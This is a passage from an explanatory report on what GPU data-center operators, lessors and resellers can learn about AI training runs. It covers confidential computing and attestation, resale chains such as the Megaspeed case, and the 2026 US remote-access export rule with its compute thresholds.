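An operator learns very little about the model from a correct label. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, the same label applied to both a small image classifier and a language model with 70 billion weights. To tell a student's exercise from a major training run, the operator also needs to know how many GPUs the job used and for how long.

The label can't identify the model either, because the classifiers rely on features that many models share in order to recognize training on models they have never seen. Gargiulo and Kulp used only statistics that don't depend on the signal's absolute strength, and their classifier gave the same label to 17 different models. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage for privacy, since their method needs no access to the weights, training data or code.

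More detailed physical measurements can sometimes reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a neural network's structure from the hardware's magnetic or electrical signals. But many companies adapt the same openly available models. If two competitors fine-tune the same model with the same software on identical servers, their power readings could be almost the same, even though their data and purposes differ.

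Power and memory readings don't show who is paying for the work. In the earlier example of the drug company, even if the neocloud labeled the workload correctly, it could trace it only to the reseller.

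## What does encryption hide from the operator?

Encryption can hide a tenant's code, data and model weights from every company that runs the building or the machines. It hides much less about the size and timing of the work, and it does not hide who pays the bill. What each company can still read depends on whether the encryption covers storage, transfer or computation, and on who holds the keys.

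### Who holds the keys

Many drives encrypt everything written to them, using keys that the server's owner manages. A technician who pulls out such a drive can't read the data on it. But the running server unlocks the drive automatically, so anyone with administrator rights can open the files. A neocloud that runs a storage service may also hold the keys to the files in it. If the tenant encrypts its files before storing them and keeps the key, the neocloud sees only their sizes, when they change and perhaps their names.

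The two ends of an encrypted connection normally agree on a temporary key to encrypt their traffic. If those ends are a researcher's laptop and the tenant's own server, the companies that carry the traffic cannot read it, though they can record addresses, times and volumes. The neocloud can read the traffic if the encrypted connection ends at a machine the neocloud controls, such as a login server.

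Neither method protects data while a program is using it, because the processor ordinarily needs it unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that the prompts, answers and weights are all readable in the server's memory during ordinary inference. Confidential computing protects this data with keys that the hardware creates for each session and keeps out of reach of the operator's software.

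| Encryption | Who holds the key | Who can't read the data | What they still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| On disk, operator's key | Lessor or neocloud | Colocation operator | Drives entering and leaving |
| On disk, tenant's key | Tenant | Storage provider and colocation operator | File sizes and times, if they run the storage |
| On the network | The two ends of the connection | Companies that carry the traffic | Addresses, times and volumes |
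| In use | The hardware | Lessor's or neocloud's administrators | Servers used, running time, power |

### How a confidential job starts

Suppose an AI company wants to train a model on a neocloud's eight-GPU B200 server without showing the neocloud the weights. It uploads the weights encrypted and leaves the key with a key-release service, a program the company runs elsewhere.

The neocloud switches the GPUs to confidential mode and starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the neocloud's software can't read. This requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP security features, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then establish a shared key and encrypt everything they send each other.

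Attestation gives the AI company evidence for all this beyond the neocloud's word. The hardware takes measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and software that started, and any change to that software would change its fingerprint. The GPU signs a report of its measurements with a private key that was fused into the chip at the factory and that no software can read. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the reports from the GPU and the processor against known good values, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

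If the measurements match, the key-release service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and starts training. If the neocloud has altered the measured software, the service withholds the key, so the neocloud can't read the weights. This check normally happens once, at startup. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the memory keys.

The exchange can leave records outside the neocloud. NVIDIA's service could log when a GPU's report arrived, and the key-release service could log when it released the key. If the drug company in the earlier example ran its own key-release service to protect its protein data, the neocloud's flow logs could contain the company's network address, which they otherwise might not.

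### Which systems support it

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Later generations can protect larger groups of GPUs and encrypt the NVLink connections between them.

| GPUs | Largest documented group | NVLink encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 8 in one server | No |
| B200, B300 | 8 in one server | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in one rack | Yes |

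To use the eight-GPU Hopper mode, the neocloud must assign the whole server to one virtual machine. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers the server's four NVLink switches as well as its GPUs. GamesBeat reported in *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* that Vera Rubin was in full production for a fall 2026 launch.

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers manage their own software on dedicated servers without giving the provider access to their models and data. NVIDIA also extended confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing, and Google Cloud as offering it on machines with GB300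 racks.

Support also depends on how the tenant runs its software. For containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, and requires all the GPUs in a server to be assigned to one confidential virtual machine. A neocloud following these rules can't divide a server among tenants, so it always knows which customer has the machine.

VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, in which 18% of organizations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so it is weak evidence about large training runs. One of the best-known GPU deployments is for inference. NVIDIA says Apple is using NVIDIA's technology to expand Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests that a phone can't handle alone.

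### What it costs

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a B300 at 99.8% of its normal rate for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI. They explain that the GPU protects its memory by blocking access rather than encrypting each byte. The slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the GPU.

How much confidential computing slows inference depends mostly on the software. Yin and Wang found that it reduced model-serving speed by 13 to 27% before they made any fixes. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30 to 40% with unmodified software and about 1 to 3% after tuning. NVIDIA reports losses of 1 to 7.5% on a B300 server.

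Encryption slows training more because the GPUs have to synchronize. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) focuses on synchronization because it happens more often than loading inputs and moves large amounts of data. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that each training step for a 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. At that rate, a ten-day run would take a little over 11 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown was 24%.

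These figures are for a single server, and a large run might lose much more. GPUs in different servers normally send data straight to the network card, but confidential mode blocked this on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. The data had to go through the processor instead, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) a second, about a tenth of the internal bandwidth Meta gives each GPU in the data center described earlier. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes a second, about a third of that bandwidth, by using many processes at once.

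Neither team measured training across servers, and both used virtual machines before NVIDIA announced the bare-metal version. A newer hardware standard, TDISP, could let the GPU and the network card exchange data directly inside the protected area. Until somebody publishes results for hundreds of servers, it's hard to know whether developers of the largest models would accept the slowdown during training.

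### What the operator still needs to see

Operators of confidential systems still have to keep the machines running. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says operators need information about health, capacity, scheduling, failures, attestation and key release. This includes the state of each server, GPU and firmware version, whether each container launched, and whether the network and the key-release service are working. They don't need prompts, answers, weights or keys.

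The workload can also report its own speed, errors and GPU utilization. The model's owner decides what the workload reports, and the operator decides whether to collect it. A neocloud that could once read these figures directly may therefore depend on the tenant for them, as a bare-metal lessor already does.

In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs give the BMC only anonymous information about the card's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. That information may or may not include the GPU's power draw. The GPUs also turn off their performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what a program is doing. CoreWeave's estimates of a job's computing rate rely on tensor core activity, so they might not work in this mode.

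Encryption makes administrator access much less revealing. In an emergency, the operator's engineers can restart, delete or move a container, but doing so doesn't give them the keys or access to the protected software. If a repair changes something that attestation measures, the key-release service stops releasing keys until someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

Attestation also adds a useful record. NVIDIA recommends logging the workload's identity, the fingerprint of its container image, the time, the decision and the reason for any failure, but omitting confidential model names. The fingerprint can be better evidence than a job name like "run-0417". If investigators found a container image on the consultancy's computers, they could check its fingerprint against the neocloud's log. A match would mean little if the image were a standard AI framework that thousands of customers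 use.

### What encryption does not conceal

Suppose the tenant in the earlier example had run its ten-day job on 512 H100s under confidential computing. The neocloud would still know that it had assigned 64 servers to this customer and when the virtual machines started and stopped. Leaving aside any slowdown, it would still charge for 122,880 GPU-hours, and the payment would come from the same account.

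The building's meters would also still record the servers' power use, which could reach about 650 kW at the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW each. Power use still varies with the workload in confidential mode. In one of Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, a B200's power rose from 545 to 712 watts in confidential mode as simultaneous requests increased from 16 to 64, and from 577 to 728 watts without it. An operator could still look for the power pattern of training, but might have to retrain its classifier because confidential mode changes the timing.

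Encryption barely changes the size of a file, so the neocloud could still estimate the model's size from the job's checkpoints, which would number about 80 over the ten days. The switches would also still count the bytes sent between servers. A tenant could disguise these volumes by adding filler data, but it would have to pay for the extra storage and might slow its job.

### How far a tenant can rely on the protection

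A tenant can't check everything that might affect its data. On B300 servers, the operator still runs the software that controls the NVLink switches, and Yin and Wang found that attestation doesn't yet cover that software or the switches' routing tables. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that outside researchers also have trouble checking NVIDIA's design, because some components are proprietary and some functions are undocumented.

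The protection is also less certain against someone with physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for more research on resisting physical attacks by well-resourced groups, and NVIDIA's white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The operator's technicians have physical access, so tenants still have to rely partly on contracts and door controls.

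### Proving chosen facts

Attestation can also help a tenant give outsiders evidence about its work without sharing the weights or the data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could support reports on how much computing a training run used, what data went into it and which techniques the developer applied.

For example, an AI company might want to show a regulator that a training run stayed below a computing limit. The company could let the regulator inspect the code of a program that counts operations, then include that program in the run. Attestation would show that this exact program had started on genuine hardware, and the program could sign its total with a key that exists only inside the protected environment. The regulator would learn the total and nothing else about the model. But the proof would cover only the machines that took part, so it would not rule out more training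 elsewhere.

Attestation alone doesn't identify the sponsor. The key fused into a GPU identifies the chip, and the measurements identify the software. If the drug company and a competitor each hired a consultancy that used the same container image, the software measurements could be identical. A consultancy could add a file naming its client to the image. Attestation could then prove that nobody had changed the file, but not that the name was correct.

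## Who knows the customer when capacity is resold?

When companies resell computing capacity, each one normally knows the companies it bills and pays, but may know no one else in the chain. Usually only the last seller knows the end user's name. That seller may not own any servers, and the company that can measure the servers may know only a reseller.

### Following the money for one run

Suppose the drug company's protein model from the earlier example takes 122,880 GPU-hours to train. The neocloud charges the reseller $2.00 per GPU-hour, or $245,760 in total. The reseller charges the consultancy $2.50, or $307,200. The consultancy charges the drug company $900,000 for a finished model and doesn't list the computing separately. The colocation operator sends the neocloud its usual monthly bill for space and power.

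Even an investigator who had all these bills couldn't match them by amount. The dates might not match either. If the reseller had paid for a year of capacity in advance, the neocloud would receive no payment around the time of the run. The reseller could have sold the rest of that capacity to other customers, so only its books would show how much of it went to the consultancy.

The paperwork is similar at every link. Two companies sign a master agreement that sets general terms, then an order form for each purchase. The seller sends invoices, and the banks on both sides record the payments. Each bank has to check its own customer, but may know the other party only as a name and an account number.

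| Record | Whom it can identify | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Master agreement | The two companies that signed | Particular machines and dates |
| Order form | The buyer, and often the site and type of GPU | The buyer's own customers |
| Invoice | The company that owes the money | Who used the machines |
| Bank record | The account holders on both sides | What the payment bought, unless the reference explains it |
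| Guarantee | A parent company or bank that pays if the tenant can't | Any part the guarantor has in the work |
| Ownership filing | Shareholders and directors | Customers |
| Pledge of equipment | A lender or customer with a claim on the servers | Whether that party uses them |
| Report to lenders | The borrower's main tenants | The tenants' customers |

Guarantees and pledges can reveal a company that is two or three links away in the resale chain. For example, a customer that pays a large deposit for servers the seller hasn't bought yet may want a claim on those servers in case the seller fails. In many countries the seller has to register such a claim, so outsiders can find the customer's name without seeing the sales contract.

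### Subletting, end users and audits

Leases and colocation licenses commonly require a tenant to get the operator's consent before handing its space to another company. Such a clause would cover a deal like Supermicro's, which passed space and power on to Lambda. It usually wouldn't cover a tenant that keeps its servers in its own cage and rents them out over the internet, because the tenant's customers never occupy the space. A neocloud can therefore sell to hundreds of companies without its landlord's consent.

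A contract restricts the resale of computing only if it mentions computing specifically. A bare-metal lessor can ban resale or require tenants to get its consent first, but it will have trouble enforcing either rule because it can't see the accounts on the server. Its flow logs might show logins from several companies' networks, but the users could be either a reseller's customers or the tenant's own contractors.

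The lessor can also require the tenant to disclose its end users. Resellers have a good commercial reason to refuse, since a lessor that knew their customers could sell to them directly. As a compromise, the reseller can promise to check its customers and hold them to the lessor's rules, without telling the lessor who they are.

The effect of a duty to disclose end users also depends on how "end user" is defined. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta counts individuals as end users, so under that definition the disclosure would be a list of engineers and might omit the company paying for their work.

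An audit clause lets one party inspect the other's records, usually after giving notice and within agreed limits, but it binds only the company that signed it. If the neocloud audited the reseller, it might find the consultancy's order. To trace that order to the drug company, it would need the consultancy's cooperation or a further audit right in the consultancy's own contract. The reseller may also have promised to keep its customers' contracts confidential.

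An operator whose tenant pays on time has little reason to use these rights until a bank or government asks questions.

### Megaspeed's chain

Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, bought NVIDIA hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia and sold access to it. US authorities are investigating whether it violated export controls, amid allegations that it diverted chips to China.

Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The sum includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it isn't revenue, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) points out.

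Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears repeatedly in the approvals as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440, both about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 systems with NVIDIA's GB300 chips for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits would have covered roughly the full price of the hardware, which is more like financing a purchase than renting a server.

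Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix recorded a $547 million order for the same number of H200 servers. Speedmatrix may well have bought those servers to serve Apex, although the matching number alone doesn't prove it.

Some contracts are harder to connect to hardware. A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement with Apex adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second). That would take about 22,600 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or twice as many if it refers to 16-bit ones.

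*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports a further connection found in company filings: Speedmatrix pledged computing and network equipment to Apex in June 2024. The pledge gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and it was still active on November 11, 2026. A search of Speedmatrix's shareholders alone could have missed Apex.

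| Companies | Documented connection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DayOne and Speedmatrix | Rental of 18 MW in Malaysia | Which servers were there and who used them |
| Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's Singapore company | About $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Malaysian and Singapore units | Whom the computing was ultimately for |
| Megaspeed and Apex | Deposits and agreements for computing services | Whether Megaspeed delivered, and who used the computing |
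| Apex and Alibaba | Ownership | Whether Alibaba used the computing itself |

The agreements within Megaspeed's group add another link to the resale chain. If Speedmatrix supplied its computing to the Singapore company, it could truthfully name that company as its customer, and an investigator would have to start again in another country.

The approvals don't identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that The New York Times had already traced how Megaspeed ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called that report groundless. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so even proof that it had rented the chips wouldn't show that the workloads were its own.

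The location of the servers is uncertain too. Speedmatrix's listed orders total 6,516 H100 and H200 servers, which would need about 66 MW at the rating used earlier. The 18 MW at DayOne could run only about a quarter of them, so if the suppliers delivered them all, most must have gone elsewhere. The Straits Times lists agreements with several other Malaysian operators, but the purchase orders it describes don't link particular servers to particular buildings.

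### Allegations and findings

There are two separate suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that somebody shipped its chips to China. The other is that Chinese companies used chips in Southeast Asia over the internet, which US rules did not fully restrict before November 2026. A colocation operator's power meters could help test the first, since a server drawing power in Malaysia isn't in China. They are little use for the second, because a job draws the same power whichever country the user is in.

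The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement. Commerce began looking into possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025, it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Commerce agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who was then in charge. The Department of Justice has since led a criminal investigation.

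NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In July, Speedmatrix ordered GB300 systems from Aivres, a server maker in California, rather than from NVIDIA. Reuters couldn't establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled. A chipmaker can refuse to sell to a company directly, but to stop an indirect sale, it has to find out who is buying from the server maker. NVIDIA now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

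On November 23, 2026, Commerce announced it was adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Sellers now need a license to supply them with anything covered by US export rules, and Commerce will normally refuse one. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing hardware. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce did not say any diversion had occurred. The paper also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

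Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Some of the most serious claims come from Culper Research, a short seller, which alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to profit if NVIDIA's share price fell, so its claims need independent support. The deposits and the pledge support the financing claim, but they aren't evidence that anyone smuggled chips.

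### What did DayOne know?

DayOne began contacting its lenders on November 24, right after the listing. It told them it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). DayOne didn't respond to a request for comment.

These reports show that DayOne knew its tenant's name and how much capacity the tenant rented. They don't describe what DayOne knew about the chips, Apex or the end users, or when it first had doubts about the tenant.

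DayOne could probably have found out more than was in the lease. The US investigation was already public, and another operator, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February. If DayOne had checked Speedmatrix's company filings, it might have found the pledge to Apex. But the pledge would have shown only that Apex had a financial interest in the equipment, not who was using it.

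Once Commerce had blacklisted Speedmatrix, DayOne could find it simply by checking its own list of tenants against the blacklist. If Commerce had listed only Apex, the same check would have missed it, unless DayOne had a separate contract with Apex.

Company names can also cause confusion. Megaspeed's approvals include a $66 million lease with "GDS". DayOne was called GDS International until 2025, by which time it was no longer part of the Chinese operator GDS Holdings. The $66 million lease could cover the same 18 MW under DayOne's old name, or it could be a different lease.

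DayOne also had a financial reason to act quickly. Its plan to sell shares in the US is on hold, and the people familiar with the matter said it would have to remove all its links to Megaspeed to win investors back.

The termination could make the case harder to investigate. If Speedmatrix takes its servers away, any logs on them will go too. DayOne would still have the contracts, and perhaps some meter readings and door logs, depending on how long it keeps them.

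### What lenders learn

*US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bridge told its lenders in a February 2026 memo that the cloud provider Zenlayer had replaced Megaspeed as a tenant. The memo named the new tenant, but a cloud provider has its own customers, and a report about a change of tenant need not name them.

Large banks can have this information and still misjudge the risk. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup lent money to a data center operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. The article's headline puts the loan at $2.8 billion.

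The two banks have added terms on US export controls and the Entity List to a possible loan for Bridge that could grow to $6.6 billion. The terms would make Bridge responsible for following those rules and could let the banks declare a default if it broke them. This would give Bridge a strong reason to ask its tenants about their customers, even if the leases didn't require it. The wording could still change. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms hadn't changed their own terms.

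Banks also learn about tenants when they guarantee the rent. Megaspeed's approvals include a seven-year, $897 million agreement with the Malaysian operator YTL for 96 MW, which required a $300 million bank guarantee. Before issuing one, a bank would normally ask where the tenant's money comes from. If it came from a large customer's deposits, the bank could know about that customer while the landlord knew only the tenant and the bank.

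### Chinese companies that rent in their own names

Nscale, a British neocloud, has about $3 billion in compute-leasing deals with Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the figure to the Financial Times. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that the deals are at different stages and that Nscale faces a review under new US export rules.

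*ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance rented 2,304 B200 GPUs from Nscale in Norway, which would be 288 servers of eight GPUs each. The deal was direct, so Nscale's invoices and machine records should both lead to ByteDance. Nscale presumably knows which servers ByteDance rented, so it could connect a run on one of them to ByteDance without a reseller's help.

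The public may not learn the customer's name. ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025, but Nscale didn't name it in the filing for its stock market listing. A landlord could also be unaware, because when Nscale rents a whole building, as it does in Barstow, the lease only has to name Nscale.

A direct customer isn't always the end user. Tencent and ByteDance both sell cloud services, so they could use rented GPUs for their own models or for their customers' work. Other Chinese developers may also rent directly. Moonshot AI was reportedly looking for NVIDIA capacity in Europe in November 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). If it signs in its own name, the neocloud will know which developer it is renting to.

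### Selling a model's output

A company can also resell computing without giving its customers access to a server. Approaching.AI, a Chinese company, sells tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to *China's top seller of AI compute has emerged without owning the GPUs* (Li, 2026), it generates those tokens largely on computing infrastructure it does not own, and it raised more than 1 billion yuan within six months while doing so.

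A customer of a service like this sends a question and gets an answer. The seller normally logs the account, the time and the number of tokens for billing. The owner of the GPUs sees the seller's inference software running all day, but the owner's flow logs may show connections only with the seller's gateway.

The server's owner can't use GPU readings to tell customers apart, because inference software processes many requests on the same GPU at the same time. If a server handles requests from 200 customers in a minute and draws 8 kW, the owner can't tell from the power reading how much of it each customer accounted for. The seller could estimate the shares from its token counts, but it would still know only its own customers, not the people using an app that one of them runs.

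This kind of resale is less of a problem for tracing a large training run, because a customer who buys only a model's answers can't use the seller's GPUs to train a new one. Some sellers also offer fine-tuning, however. The seller could also train a model itself on the servers it rents, and the servers' owner would then have to tell that training apart from the seller's inference.

### Marketplaces and brokers

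GPU marketplaces can add a link to the resale chain that lasts only a few days. On SF Compute, for example, buyers don't have to explain what they will run. But a marketplace has to collect payment and give buyers access, so it will usually have an account and payment details for each buyer. How much the server owner learns depends on what the marketplace passes on.

Whether a neocloud knows who the buyer is also depends on who signs the contract. Some brokers only introduce the buyer to the neocloud and take a commission. The buyer then signs a contract with the neocloud, which learns the buyer's name. Other brokers buy capacity and resell it at a higher price. The neocloud's customer is then the broker, and the buyer may not appear in the neocloud's records.

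A broker that buys and resells capacity could know a lot about its customers. Before extending credit to the consultancy, it might ask for company accounts, a director's passport and a description of the project. The consultancy might also name the drug company to show that it had a paying client. The broker would not need a login to the servers for any of this. It could pass the neocloud's access details to the consultancy and never collect any GPU readings.

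The neocloud could measure the power of every GPU and know when each server restarted, but it would bill the broker rather than the broker's customers. If the broker sold the same 64 servers to three customers in turn during one month, the neocloud's accounts might show a single tenant for the whole month. The neocloud might infer from its readings that one job had stopped and another had begun on the 17th, but it would need the broker's sales records to know that the servers had gone to a different customer that day.

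## What must each layer find out, record and hand over?

Since November 19, 2026, US export rules have required companies that run data centers abroad to find out who uses much of the computing they sell. A neocloud may need a license because of a reseller's customers, even if it knows only the reseller's name. Other laws make operators keep records or hand them over, but few require anyone to identify the end user.

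### From selling chips to renting them out

The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates that license requirement to November 2023. But according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules didn't cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy.

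The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips rather than the rental service. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to send them from one foreign country to another, if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company from a listed country. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China.

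A transfer within a foreign country also requires a license. US export rules define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a neocloud can need a license without moving a server. For example, it might buy GPUs to serve a Japanese bank and rent them to a Chinese AI company a year later. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this duty applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale.

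The rule covers both training and inference, so an operator doesn't need a classifier to tell them apart. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social media app. To use this exemption, the operator has to know what the GPUs are doing. The classifiers described earlier can separate training from inference, but nobody has shown that they can separate a video recommender from a chatbot, so the operator would probably have to rely on the customer's description.

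### The ultimate-parent test

The rule applies to a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a listed country. Apex, the Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, would therefore count as Chinese. A company whose parent is in Singapore would not, even if most of its revenue came from China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires operators to do "robust due diligence" on customers beyond where they are headquartered, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the listed countries. A neocloud should therefore notice a customer's 10% Chinese shareholder, although that shareholder alone wouldn't make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese.

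Sellers received similar advice before November. After the bureau issued guidance in May 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. Another law firm's summary on Mondaq recommended identifying the parent company before shipping anything. It also described a limited, temporary reprieve for genuine data center operators that were already using the chips.

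The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a company from a listed country. "Indirect" covers a reseller's customers, and "for" might even cover the sponsor. If the drug company in the earlier example had its headquarters in Shanghai, the government could argue that the consultancy in Singapore was using the computing power for it. The drug company's lawyers could reply that their client bought a finished model and never had access to any computing power.

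### What counts as knowledge

Under US export rules, knowledge includes being sure of a fact and being aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards what it has seen or deliberately avoids finding out.

Suppose a new reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a neocloud, won't name its owners, and asks for support in Chinese during Beijing office hours. The language and the hours prove little, since many people in Singapore speak Chinese and the two cities share a time zone. The refusal to name the owners is more serious, and the neocloud couldn't safely ignore it. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, an earlier alert from Wiley, reports that the warning signs the bureau listed in 2025 include being unable to determine where a customer or its parent is headquartered.

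### How many GPUs exceed the limit?

The rule applies when the chips a customer can use have a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. If a chip supports several levels of precision, the highest result counts.

At the 8-bit speed given earlier, an H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000.

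| GPU | TPP of each GPU | GPUs needed to exceed the limit | Eight-GPU servers | Rated power of those servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | About 970 kW |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 | 42 | About 600 kW |

These are small clusters by current standards. The 95 H100 servers would draw little more than 5% of the 18 MW that Speedmatrix rented from DayOne, and about a tenth of the 10 MW at which earlier US guidance recommended extra scrutiny of a data center. A building's power meter can therefore show that a tenant is big enough to exceed the limit, but this is true of nearly every serious AI tenant.

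The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance reportedly rented from Nscale in Norway come to about 83 million TPP, or seven times the limit. The 512 H100s in the earlier training example come to 8.1 million, so a Chinese company could rent them without triggering this part of the rule.

The TPP limit restricts the speed of the hardware but not how long the customer can use it. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer with enough time could therefore train a substantial model without exceeding the limit.

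An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading a customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule combines "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would have a total of 12.7 million TPP. If the sites belonged to unconnected companies, each would have only 6.3 million, and each company might not know about the other.

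The rule's introduction also leaves unclear whether to add customers together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country, and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit only if they were counted together. A cautious operator would count them that way until the government clarifies the point.

Data centers that provided this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", but it is unclear from this wording whether continuing the service would itself be a violation.

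### Landlords, server owners and resellers

The rule fits a company that owns both the building and the servers. It is harder to apply when different companies control each layer.

| Layer | What it needs to find out | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | Whether the buyer's data center will serve companies from listed countries | How far to check the buyer's own customers |
| Colocation operator | Its tenants' headquarters and owners | Whether it is the "operator" that needs a license |
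| Bare-metal lessor or neocloud | Who gets the computing, directly or indirectly, and how much | How to check a reseller's customers |
| Reseller | Its customers' headquarters and owners | Whether it makes a transfer if it owns no chips |

The server owner has the clearest duty, because it decides who uses the chips. The duty of colocation operators is less clear. A company like DayOne operates a data center in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't own the chips or choose the tenant's customers. A site owner that only collects rent has an even weaker connection to any transfer.

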